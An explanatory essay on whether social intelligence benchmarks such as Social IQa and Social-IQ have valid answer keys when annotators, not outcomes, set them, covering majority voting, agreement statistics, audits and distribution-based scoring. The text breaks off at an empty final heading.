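# Validity of social intelligence benchmarks whose correct answers are set by annotators instead of outcomes

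## What a keyed answer is and what could make it right

Social intelligence benchmarks test how well a person or an AI system understands what somebody in a situation feels, thinks or wants, and what would be sensible to say or do next. Psychologists were already arguing about such tests in the 1930s, and AI researchers now give similar ones to language models. Many are multiple choice so that a computer can mark thousands of answers at once, but someone must first decide which answer counts as correct. The designers usually take that answer from a group, such as paid online workers, experts or a sample of the public, without checking what happened when someone acted on it.

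In one item from Social IQa, a benchmark in which crowdworkers chose each correct answer by majority vote, Ash failed a test, retook it and made up for the failure. The question is whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud as a result. All three answers are defensible. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had five people rate each option by itself, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer. The most plausible option also differed from the official answer in 22.4% of the 250 items that they sampled from Social IQa and a general commonsense test. What would make one of Ash's three feelings the correct answer?

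An item is one test question, with a situation and answer options. The key, or keyed answer, is the option that the test counts as correct, and the distractors are the options it counts as wrong. An annotator is a person, whether a paid worker or an expert, whose judgement helps to set or check the key. An outcome label instead records what happened after someone acted, such as whether a listener came to agree with the speaker. Item writers in education follow the rule that an item has exactly one right answer. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that AI researchers were considerably less strict about quality. Of the 39 multiple-choice datasets it surveyed, 23% reported no quality control.

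### Six grounds for a key

When somebody disputes a key, its designers have at least six things to appeal to.

1. The writer's intention. Whoever wrote the Ash item may simply have had relief in mind. The key is then wrong only if the writer ticked the wrong box, or described a situation that fails to convey what they meant. Nothing about how people really feel after a retake could overturn it.

2. A majority. Designers ask a group and take the commonest answer, which gives a consensus key; the MSCEIT, a widely used test of emotional intelligence, has one. The usual rationale, as Wilhelm (2005) in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence* reports it, is that many important human abilities have no universally accepted standard of correctness. To show that a consensus key is wrong, a critic has to show that the vote misrepresents the group. With small panels this is not far-fetched. Suppose that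 60% of a population favour "relieved" and 40% favour "proud". A random panel of five will still vote for "proud" about 32% of the time.

3. Experts. An expert key comes from people with special knowledge of the subject. It is wrong if the experts are mistaken, so a critic needs some route to the truth that does not run through another panel of experts. Wilhelm files expert keys and majority keys together, as two varieties of agreement with an authority.

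4. A theory. Someone derives the key from a general account of emotion or conduct. If relief is what people feel when a feared result fails to arrive, the key is "relieved". If pride is what follows a success that people credit to their own effort, the key is "proud". The theory may be false, or it may be true and not imply the keyed option. For Ash, both of these small theories could be true together, and then theory picks no winner.

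5. A verifiable fact. Two people in a video are married or they are not. A fact-based key is wrong if the record is wrong, and a marriage certificate can correct it whatever the annotators think. Ash is an invented character, so there is no record to consult.

6. An observed outcome. Someone tries something, and the designers take the key from the result. A recording error would make it wrong. So would a hidden cause, such as a listener who was going to agree anyway. And one success says little about whether the same words would work on the next listener.

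Designers often rely on several of these at once. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 137 items built on a framework drawn from classical theories of social intelligence and interviews with experts. Two researchers wrote responses for each item, ranging from best to worst. Twelve trained evaluators then rated the items, including the accuracy of the reference answers, and sent back any that scored below 3.5 out of 5. The key therefore rests on the writers' intention, a theory and expert approval, but not on any fact or outcome. Five language models reproduced the keyed ranking on 75.1% of items on average, compared with 70.4% for a group of 14 educated Chinese adults. Because nobody tried the responses out on real people, these scores can't show whether the models recognise good conduct better than those adults do or are mostly better at reproducing how research psychologists like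 to describe it.

### What most people think, what someone felt, what would work

What could make a keyed answer right depends on the question. "What would most people say Ash feels?", "What does Ash feel?" and "What could a friend say that would get Ash to sit the next exam?" are different questions, but they look much the same in multiple-choice form.

If the keyed answer is meant to be what most people would say, then the majority answer in a large, representative vote is correct by definition.

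A label chosen by outside annotators does not settle what a particular person felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Six outside annotators and five language models then labelled each post, and the study took the majority label from each group. Agreement between these majority labels and the writers' own labels was between 0 and 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, depending on the emotion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One writer labelled a post introducing a pet dove with love, excitement and optimism, but the text gave a stranger little evidence of those emotions. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar gap in customer-service conversations, where outside annotators sometimes labelled a message neutral when its writer reported annoyance.

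Writers' labels of their own feelings may also be wrong. Because no outsider can verify what a person felt, Li and colleagues kept some labels that looked spurious. Self-reports are therefore less reliable evidence than a record such as a marriage certificate, though it is hard to see why strangers' votes would be more accurate.

The only way to find out whether an action would work is to try it. A crowd can agree on advice that sounds sensible but fails with the person it is meant for. *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark of real-world persuasion scenarios, offers a partial check, because annotators compared the keyed description of a person's state of mind with that person's actual reply, which the tested models do not see.

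People know a lot about one another, so a majority opinion is still evidence about feelings and actions, though it can be wrong. Ash doesn't exist, so nobody could find out how Ash feels, even though the item is worded as a question about a particular person. It can be read more charitably as a question about either what most people would say or what people who pass a retake usually feel. A crowdworker vote answers the first question. Asking people who have just passed a retake would be a better way to answer the second.

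### Reliability, criterion validity and construct validity

A test is reliable if it gives much the same result on another day, with another marker, or with a different half of the items. Validity concerns what the result means, and psychologists argue for it in more than one way.

Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts a result measured separately from the test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks but uses a block test because the score may predict something the employer does care about. The investigator correlates the test scores with an independent measure of that result, and doesn't have to say what the block test itself measures.

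Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability in the test's name. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation of the score. Once the tester claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should give different results from a threat to their grades. The tester has to keep checking such explanations until they are implausible. Anyone who calls a benchmark a measure of social intelligence needs evidence of this kind.

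Checking a test against a criterion doesn't always settle whether the test is valid, because sometimes, as Cronbach and Meehl put it, "the criterion is no more valid than the test". In their example, a psychologist treats a patient's habit of counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity, and checks this sign against a psychiatrist's rating. When questioned, the psychiatrist admits to having rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the man straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. A benchmark with a consensus or expert key has the same problem, with annotators in the psychiatrist's role. Its scores measure how closely a test-taker follows the annotators, and the annotators' accuracy needs separate evidence.

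A weak criterion can still be a starting point. Cronbach and Meehl point out that thermometers were first judged against people's sense of hot and cold. The thermometer became the better standard because observers agreed on its readings and the readings corresponded to melting points and gas pressures.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats criterion evidence as one part of construct validity, and applies validity to the meaning people give to scores instead of to the test. On that view, a high score on items like Ash's could be good evidence that a model knows what crowdworkers would say and still be poor evidence that it could comfort anyone. Messick named two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out important parts of the ability (construct underrepresentation), or something irrelevant may affect the scores (construct-irrelevant variance). For example,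 clues in the answer options may let people find the key without understanding the situation.

Tests of social intelligence have a poor record of showing that they measure a separate ability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) revisited R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. The subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while recognition of mental states correlated with vocabulary at .47. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data totally failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

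### What agreement among annotators measures

Designers commonly defend a key by reporting how far the annotators agreed. The raw percentage can mislead, since annotators who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes the guessing out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators choose among three options and each uses all three equally often. By chance, both will pick a given option 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time, so across the three options they will agree on 1/3 of items. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. If they agree on 80% of items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.70. Chance agreement is much higher when one category dominates. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case in which 95% of utterances belong to one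 category and 5% to another. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so annotators who agree on 90% of the utterances have done slightly worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Its value depends on the task as well as the annotators. On the Social IQa items, Palta and colleagues got an alpha of 0.46 when annotators rated options one at a time and 0.66 when they saw all three and picked the best.

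A high coefficient is evidence of reliability. It suggests that the annotators understood the instructions in the same way and would keep applying them consistently. Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for validity, because if annotators disagree, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. But they add that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same thing, and validity as agreement between very different ones. Crowdworkers who read the same text under the same instructions are using very similar methods, so by this definition their agreement is evidence of reliability.

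In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three language models from different companies diagnose pupils' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. The models agreed with one another at kappas of .755 to .781, but with the human reference labels at only .524 to .597. All three tended to diagnose conceptual gaps where the human raters had not. A designer who had keyed these excerpts by a vote of the models could have reported respectable agreement for a key that often contradicted the human one. The human labels are not a gold standard either, since the two raters began at a kappa of .588 and had to talk through 29 disputed excerpts. Agreement is higher still when the methods are more alike, and *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports consistency coefficients of .994 to .996 for a single model annotating the same texts five times.

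A mismatch between a model's answer and a human label is just as hard to interpret. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists three possibilities: the model is wrong, the label is wrong, or the text allows several defensible interpretations. Ash's item looks like an example of the third.

Agreement among annotators is evidence that a label is correct when they have access to the relevant fact. In the study by Li and colleagues, the posts on which outsiders matched authors almost perfectly were the ones that named the feeling outright, with "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. Both groups of human annotators, those who shared the author's age group, gender and race and those who did not, reached majority decisions on all the emotion labels for 91% of posts. But these majority labels showed only low to fair agreement with the authors' own.

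## Social IQa: answers chosen by a majority of crowdworkers

Social IQa, the source of the Ash example, has 37,588 items. Each describes a situation in a sentence or two, asks a question about somebody in it and offers three answers. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) presented it in *SOCIAL IQA* as the first large-scale test of whether AI systems can reason about everyday social situations. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to write almost everything and then vote on the answers. Hiring experts to decide that many correct answers would have been very expensive.

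### How an item came about

Social IQa is built from ATOMIC, a database of about 24,000 short events, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor", with notes on their causes and effects. There are nine types of notes, including what PersonX needed to do beforehand, what PersonX will want to do next and how other people will feel. Each item then went through six steps.

1. A worker turned the event into an ordinary sentence, such as "Alex spilled food all over the floor", for 35 cents.
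2. A worker received the sentence with a question based on one of the nine types, such as "What will Alex want to do next?" The worker added some detail to the situation (the food "made a huge mess") and wrote two right answers and two wrong ones.
3. In a separate task, workers saw the same situation with a different question, such as "What did Alex need to do before this?", and wrote two right answers to that. "Have slippery hands" is a fair answer to the new question and a bad answer to the old one, so it could serve as a distractor for the old one.
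4. Sap and colleagues picked one of the right answers at random. From the four wrong answers they kept the ones that followed least from the right one.
5. Three workers chose the best of the three options. The 1,954 development items and 2,224 test items, which researchers use to compare models, went through a second vote with five workers. The majority's choice became the key, and items without a majority went out.
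6. A program that looks for stylistic giveaways removed some of the easier items from the development and test sets.

The borrowed answers in step 3 were the main innovation. People who set out to write a wrong answer tend to leave clues in the wording, for example by making it gloomier than the right answer, and a model can learn to spot them. Someone writing a right answer to another question has no reason to leave such clues. Sap and colleagues compared the emotional tone of the options using a dictionary that rates words, and found that borrowed answers were much closer in tone to the right answers than handwritten wrong answers were. Some clues remained, since BERT-large, a language model of the time, picked the right answer 45.5% of the time from the options alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

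A borrowed answer is something a worker believed to be true of the situation, so it may also answer the original question, which would make it a bad distractor. The procedure deliberately pairs similar question types, and a word like "proud" could answer both "How would Ash feel afterwards?" and "How would you describe Ash?" The check in step 4 doesn't catch this because it compares the wrong answers with the right answer, not with the situation. If the right answer is "relieved", "proud" could pass the check because relief doesn't imply pride, even though Ash may well feel both.

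### The case for one right answer

Sap and colleagues' procedure implies a case that each question has a single right answer, though they don't argue it at length. The situations are ordinary ones in which people easily make the intended inference. For example, someone who has just spilled food all over the floor will want to mop up, not taste it. The distractors should be wrong, because workers wrote them either as wrong answers or as answers to a different question. When workers voted, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. New workers then answered 900 items from the development set and 900 from the test set, and chose the keyed answer 87% and 84% of the time, respectively. If people who don't know each other consistently choose the same answer, it is probably the one that common sense gives.

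This is convincing for the spilled food item, and many Social IQa items are like it. But kappa and human accuracy are both averages, so they can't show how many items are close calls. A kappa of 0.70 on three equally used options means that two workers agree about 80% of the time. That would happen if every item split workers 89 to 11, and almost all the keys would then be reliable. It would also happen if 58% of items were unanimous and the other 42% split workers 60 to 40, which would leave a large minority of the keys uncertain.

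Discarding items without a majority doesn't help much with items that divide people closely either. An odd number of voters always produces a majority unless all three options get votes. If people are evenly split between two options, three or five voters will still produce a majority, and the item will be kept.

### Five voters and a close question

Suppose again that 60% of people would say Ash feels relieved and 40% would say proud. "Proud" becomes the key if three, four or all five workers on a random panel choose it:

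P(3 votes) = 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.230

P(4 votes) = 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.077

P(5 votes) = 0.4⁵ = 0.010

The sum is 0.317, which gives the earlier figure of 32%. A model that always gives the popular answer therefore scores about 68% on such items. To score higher, it would have to predict how a particular panel of five happened to vote or pick up some clue in the wording, because understanding people better wouldn't help.

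A person drawn at random from the same public does worse than this model and is right about 54% of the time. That person says "relieved" with probability 0.6, an answer that is right 68% of the time, and "proud" with probability 0.4, an answer that is right 32% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other splits.

| How the public splits | Less popular answer becomes the key | Score for always giving the popular answer | Score of a random member of the public |
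|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 32% | 68% | 54% |
| 70–30 | 16% | 84% | 63% |
| 80–20 | 6% | 94% | 77% |
| 90–10 | 1% | 99% | 89% |

Majority votes pick the less popular answer mostly on close questions, and larger panels reduce these errors slowly. If crowdworkers as a whole would split 60–40 on a question, a panel of 25 still marks the less popular answer as correct about 15% of the time, and it takes about 100 voters to get that down to 2%. Social IQa's development and test items went through two votes, which may also have helped. If an item had to produce the same winner among three workers and then among five, the less popular answer would be marked correct on about 20% of the surviving 60–40 items.

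This arithmetic also affects comparisons between models and people. If the 87% human accuracy is an average over individual workers, and every miss comes from a 60–40 item while all the other items are unanimous, then about 28% of the items are 60–40. A model that always gives the popular answer would score 91%, four points above the human average, just by predicting what most people would say. The real mixture of items is surely messier, but a model that scores a few points above the human figure on a majority-keyed test may simply give the popular answer more consistently than the average person does.

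### Rating each option by itself

Palta and colleagues, whose ratings of Ash's three feelings opened this discussion, provide the most direct evidence of how common close calls are. They sampled 125 development items from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense with five options per item. They collected 5,000 plausibility ratings on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "plausible". Each annotator rated at most one option per item, so they could not compare options. In a separate task, annotators saw the whole item and picked the best option. Five people voted on each item, and five more voted if the leading option was less than two votes ahead.

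The isolated ratings contradicted the key on 22.4% of items in each benchmark, but the fresh majority votes matched it on more than 87%.

Social IQa's distractors are often reasonable. The second-best option had an average rating of 2.88, just short of "plausible", and even the worst option averaged 2.12, compared with 1.43 for the worst option in CommonsenseQA. When two options are both likely, people forced to choose may still lean the same way. The answer key then reflects a real but slight preference, yet choosing the runner-up scores no better than choosing an absurd answer.

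Palta and colleagues read the 28 mismatched items from each benchmark and categorized their flaws. An item could have several, and the most common were ambiguity and options that don't fit the question.

- **Ambiguity.** Robin sees what a mess Aubrey is and changes her into clean clothes. Is Robin "a kind caretaker", "a reliable friend" or "like a person who puts in thought"? It depends on how the two know each other, and the item doesn't tell the reader.
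- **Options that don't fit.** Jesse has had a haircut, and Riley is looking at him. The question is what will happen to Jesse, but the options are "give a compliment to Jesse about his hair", "go for a haircut" and "see Jesse's haircut". None of these is something that can happen to Jesse.
- **An incoherent question.** Remy happily answered a silly question. "Why did Remy do this?" comes with the options "know the answer", "think about fun" and "have fun".
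- **No good answer.** Skylar went back to check the stove. Asked what Skylar needed to do before this, the test-taker can choose "anxious", "good" or "needed to have turned on the toaster".

Several of these look like accidents of the borrowing procedure. "Anxious" would be a sensible answer to a question about how Skylar felt, and giving a compliment would be a sensible answer to one about what Riley will do next. Ash's item suggests that a borrowed answer meant to be wrong can also fit the question too well. In Skylar's item, the borrowed-looking answers are so obviously unsuitable that a test-taker can choose the toaster by elimination, without knowing why someone would worry about a stove.

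The researchers also sorted equal numbers of randomly chosen unflagged items and found no prominent flaw in most of them, so the ratings do seem to pick out worse items. But the researchers don't report hiding from themselves which items were flagged, and knowing this could have made them more likely to find fault with those items.

The ratings are themselves noisy. "Relieved" got 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4 for Ash, and "proud" got 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5. If the person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, the two would have tied at 4.8. If individual ratings of an option have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two five-person averages has a standard error of about 0.63. The average gap between the best and second-best options in Social IQa was only 1.10, so chance alone must have produced some of the mismatches. The small-panel problem therefore applies here too, and 22.4%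 shouldn't be read as the share of wrong keys.

The accuracy figures help to narrow it down. They show how often test-takers who saw the whole item chose the official key.

| | Social IQa, mismatched items | Social IQa, other items | CommonsenseQA, mismatched items | CommonsenseQA, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
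| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |

Even on the mismatched Social IQa items, people who saw all three options picked the key about 71% of the time. For only around 6% of the sample, another option was more plausible and a new vote also went against the key. Those keys are probably wrong even by the benchmark's own standard. For most of the other mismatched items, people repeatedly pick the key, but it is doubtful that the key is true of the person described.

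Models lost more than people did on the mismatched Social IQa items, about 30 points on average compared with 23. GPT-4's 53.8% is close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between two good options. This could mean that models understand social situations less well, or equally that they don't share the annotators' slight preferences.

A written chain of reasoning shows how slight they can be. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints the reasoning that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, produced for Ash's item. The reasoning covers relief from anxiety, satisfaction at an achievement and the more personal nature of pride, and it includes an acknowledgement that more than one option is possible. R1's final answer is "accomplished", on the grounds that the word is more directly related to effort. Palta and colleagues' raters found that option the least plausible, but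 it's hard to point to a mistake about people in R1's reasoning.

Human preferences on these questions also change when people read arguments about the options. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and language models rated options after reading short machine-written arguments for or against them. When they read arguments on both sides, they rated the answer marked correct lower and the other options higher. The workers who chose Social IQa's correct answers had no such arguments to read, so their votes are closer to first impressions. First impressions matter in social life, but if a little reflection narrows the gap between the answer marked correct and the other options, a model that reflects at length may score lower as a result.

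### Showing a model one option or all three

For several years, low scores on Social IQa served as evidence that language models were bad at understanding people. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest models. It scored 55% at best, more than 30 points below people. They concluded that GPT-3 lacked this kind of social intelligence "out-of-the box", and that making models bigger was probably not the most effective way to fix this.

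The scoring method accounts for part of such gaps. The workers who set the key saw all three options together, but the testers gave GPT-3 only the situation and the question. They then calculated the probability it assigned to the words of each answer and counted the most probable answer as its choice. This measures how likely a phrase is to come next, and some phrases are more likely than others for reasons unrelated to Ash.

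In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) tested the same models with the answer options considered separately and with them listed together. With separate options, nearly all the models scored between 49% and 58%, regardless of size. When the options were listed together and the model only had to name a letter, Llama 3 70B rose from 51.2% to 72.9% and Qwen 14B from 56.2% to 78.6%. The best models then scored about 5 points below people. On this evidence, much of the gap that researchers had attributed to a lack of social common sense came from giving models a harder task than the human test-takers had.

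This fits what Palta and colleagues found in people, who also agreed less when they judged options in isolation. The keys are answers to the comparative question "Which of these is best?"

The change of format doesn't explain every low score, since a version of GPT-3 got only 56% in a later test that did list the options. Some of the errors in the 2022 study were also clearly misunderstandings of people. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children over the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 answered "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want. The majority's answer, "let Aubrey know that they are appreciated", is clearly better. GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points lower on questions about secondary characters like Tracy than on questions about the main character, which suggests a real weakness in keeping track of who wants what.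 Answers chosen by a majority can therefore be used to detect a misunderstanding when a wrong option fits a different character.

### An audit of all 1,954 development items

Palta and colleagues covered about 6% of the development set. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, went through all of it. Two researchers reviewed each item under the supervision of a third, and they judged 576 of the 1,954 items (29.5%) to be flawed:

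- 85 had structural flaws, such as duplicate questions, repeated options or broken grammar.
- 361 had semantic flaws. Some assigned an action to the wrong person or got the order of events wrong, and others were so vague that several options were equally plausible.
- 130 had pragmatic flaws, meaning answers that don't match how people ordinarily behave or feel.

They then scored five models on the whole set and on the 1,378 items that remained. Each model's two scores give an estimate of its score on the removed items, with a rounding error of up to three points.

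| Model | All 1,954 items | 1,378 items kept | 576 items removed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 80% | 92% | 51% |

By this calculation, about 70% of o1-preview's errors were on the flawed items, which make up less than a third of the test. GPT-4 scores slightly higher than o1-preview on the full set but slightly lower on the cleaned one. Its lead on the full set comes from choosing the official key more often on items that the auditors considered defective, so it would be odd to treat that lead as a sign of better social reasoning.

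There are two reasons to be cautious about the cleaned scores. First, Mousavi and colleagues looked for flaws partly by investigating items where a model seemed to lose marks despite sensible reasoning. If this made them more likely to notice flaws in items that models had missed, removing those items would automatically raise the scores. Second, their verdicts are expert judgements that were not checked against any outcome. When two researchers reject an item as too vague, they overrule a majority of crowdworkers who were able to answer it. Removing duplicates and ungrammatical items is unlikely to be controversial, but the largest category, semantic flaws, includes questions of interpretation.

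The paper also describes o1-preview's 92% as surpassing human accuracy. The comparison is unfair to people because the human figure, 87%, comes from a sample of the original development set, which includes flawed items. On the Social IQa items that Palta and colleagues didn't flag, human annotators chose the keyed answer 94.4% of the time. Those aren't quite the same items that o1-preview answered, but the result suggests that people would also score higher on a cleaned set.

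Mousavi and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every item in the cleaned set. The rewordings were supposed to keep the same meaning, but all the models' scores changed noticeably. They take this as evidence that the models depend on surface patterns. They may be right, but they checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, and where two options are close, a small change in wording could reasonably change a person's answer too.

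o1-preview dates from 2024, so its results are old as of late 2026, but they already left little room for improvement. A model that got every cleaned item right and matched o1-preview on the flawed ones would score about 86% on the full set. To score much higher, it would have to get better at predicting the official answers to flawed questions. Social IQa is therefore of very little use for comparing current models.

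Developers have been building harder tests, such as SoMBench, which *ZenGen* (2026) introduced. It has 3,481 expert-verified items about mental states, relationships and social norms, and the best of 20 models scored 72.08%. The designers wrote harder variants of their first items, used models to filter them, and then had people check that each answer was determinate, which is the check Social IQa most needed. It's unclear how many of the best model's errors are real misunderstandings, though, because we don't know how often independent readers would choose the answers marked correct.

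### Scoring against the whole spread of answers

The easiest fix would be to keep the majority key but report the score as agreement with the majority instead of accuracy, since the votes can support that more modest claim. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) comes close to this. For 4,407 statements, it measures how often a model's rating matches the human majority's, and it scores people against the majority too. Each person rated only 50 statements, so it compares a model with a person on the 50 that person rated.

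A more ambitious fix is to drop the single correct answer. Psychologists sometimes give each answer credit in proportion to the share of people who chose it. With language models, researchers can go further by sampling many answers from a model and comparing their distribution with the human one. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024) did this in *Every Answer Matters* for open-ended questions about everyday actions. A typical question asks for the purpose, tool, time or place of "putting cheese on the pizza". They collected 100 human answers to each of 101 questions and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "kettle" and "teapot" count as one. The model answers each question many times, and a program sorts its answers into the same groups.

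The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of people whose answer falls in group x, and Q(x) is the share of the model's answers in that group. D is 0 when the shares match, and it grows quickly when the model rarely gives an answer that many people give.

In the earlier example, the imaginary public splits 60–40 between "relieved" and "proud". A model that also answers 60–40 gets the best possible score, 0. One that answers 50–50 scores 0.02, and one that answers 90–10 scores 0.31. A model that always says "relieved" would score infinity, because it gives no weight to "proud". Cheng and colleagues avoid this by adding one dummy answer to every group, which lowers the score to about 1.2 if the public and the model each give 100 answers. Always giving the popular answer is still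 the worst of these four strategies, although it is the best one available under a majority key.

Cheng and colleagues collected 100 answers per question because, with up to eight groups of answers, a sample of that size diverges from the true distribution by less than 0.2 with 95% confidence. A panel of five is far too small to meet that limit. On their test questions, the answers of a new group of 30 people had a divergence of 0.06 from the original 100, while GPT-4's had 0.66. This gap between people and GPT-4 is much larger than the gap in multiple-choice accuracy between people and models of the same period. The questions cover only a limited part of common sense, and the paper lists social understanding among the areas worth adding.

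Using the method on Social IQa would cost about $29,000, based on 100 answers to each of the 1,954 development items at the 15 cents per answer that they paid. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it is 20 times as many judgements as a five-person panel needs. The score is also harder to interpret than a figure like 87% correct, because a divergence of 0.66 means little without a human figure to compare it with.

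The target distribution also depends on who answers. Cheng and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States, and note that the social outcome of an event can vary a great deal between cultures, with each outcome valid. Chen and colleagues compared 15 items that appear in four datasets, each with its own group of annotators, who judged whether one sentence follows from another. The groups gave identical proportions in only 2.2% of comparisons, partly because they differed so much in size (one had 4 annotators and another had 100). But the order of the options, from most to least popular, also stayed the same in only 43.3% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues recommend scoring the order as well as the proportions, since the order is more stable.

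A split vote is also ambiguous. A 60–40 split might mean that most people in Ash's position would feel relieved and the rest would feel proud, or that nearly everyone would feel both and the voters had to pick one. Rating each option separately can distinguish these cases, because two options can both score highly. *SocialNLI* (2025) does this for inferences about people in dialogues. Most of the inferences are, by design, neither objectively true nor false. People rate how plausible each one is, and a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match theirs. Such ratings would allow both "relieved" and "proud" to be good answers, but they can be noisy, as they were for Ash with five raters per option.

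Matching the public's spread of opinion is also the wrong goal for some uses of a model. It suits a researcher simulating a survey, who needs the answer favored by 40% of people as well as the one favored by 60%. But a friend asking what to say to Ash needs one good suggestion, and a model that reproduces public opinion will offer the less popular answer four times in ten, whether or not it would help Ash.

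## Social-IQ: wrong options that reveal the right one

Better voting and scoring can improve a test's right answers, but a test can also fail because of its wrong answers, even if everyone agrees that they are wrong. The clearest example is Social-IQ, a different test from Social IQa. It asks about YouTube videos of people talking, arguing and teasing one another. One question is "Why doesn't the man step in when the two women are arguing?"

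*Social-IQ* (Zadeh, Chan and colleagues, 2019) contains 7,500 questions about 1,250 videos. Each question has four right answers and three wrong ones, averaging about ten words each. There are several right answers because more than one explanation can be correct. A test-taker sees only one of them at a time, next to one wrong answer in the two-option version or three in the four-option version. The test-taker therefore never has to choose between two right answers, unlike in the Ash example, where "relieved" and "proud" were both options.

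### Who wrote the answers

Zadeh and colleagues trained 50 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on the test over 14 months. For each video, two students each wrote three questions, with one right and one wrong answer per question. Another two checked the questions and answers. Two more students, who had not seen the existing answers, then added three right answers and two wrong ones to every question. A final pair checked that the answers were varied and correctly labelled. The researchers monitored the students' work every week, held eight workshops and paid small rewards for creative questions and answers.

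The paper gives several signs that this worked. People got 95.08% right on the two-option task, compared with 64.82% for the best model. Right and wrong answers had similar lengths, so picking the longer one wouldn't help. A model given the questions and answers without the videos scored only 57% with two options and 29% with four, which Zadeh and colleagues described as "minimal bias".

If right and wrong answers are equally common, the 95% human agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.90, well above Social IQa's 0.70. But that agreement was measured at the checking stage, so the people who agreed with the writers were students with the same training. The evidence about giveaways is weaker, because a model can miss a clue that is there.

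### A perfect score without the questions

A stricter check is the answer-only baseline, the accuracy a model reaches when it sees the options without the question or the situation. If the options contain no clues, this accuracy should be about 50% with two options and 25% with four.

In *DeSIQ*, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) trained T5-small, a small language model, on only Social-IQ's answer options. On the development set, which it had not trained on, it scored 100% with both two and four options. An older kind of model, similar to the one in the original check, scored 59% and 35% on the same task. The options had revealed the correct answer from the start, but the original check used a model too weak to detect this.

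A newer edition has a milder form of the problem. CMU MultiComp Lab's *Social-IQ 2.0 Challenge @ ICCV 2023* (2023) describes over 1,000 videos, including film clips and scenes in cars, and more than 6,000 questions. Almost all the questions and answers were new, but Guo and colleagues found that T5-small still scored 63% from the four options alone, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. It scored 65% when they added the question, 64% with the question and transcript, and 62% with the question and video. Anyone who saw only the 62% might have concluded that the model understood the videos moderately well.

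It isn't clear what the clue is. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) noticed that right and wrong answers in Social-IQ often differ in how positive or negative they sound. They attributed this to the difficulty of social reasoning, which makes the annotators' expertise especially important. Tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a difference that is often but not always present wouldn't produce a perfect score. Guo and colleagues plotted the options' numerical representations and found right and wrong answers in clearly separate regions, but they didn't identify the wording that separates the two. A perfect score on sentences written by dozens of students is odd enough to suggest a technical cause, such as a difference in how the data files store right and wrong answers, and nobody seems to have ruled this out.

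A model has to learn the clue from many examples. GPT-3, which wasn't trained on Social-IQ, scored 58% on the two-option version when it saw the question and the options, and three worked examples didn't help. The flaw therefore matters most for models trained on Social-IQ's training questions, including those in the original paper.

### Swapping the right and wrong answers

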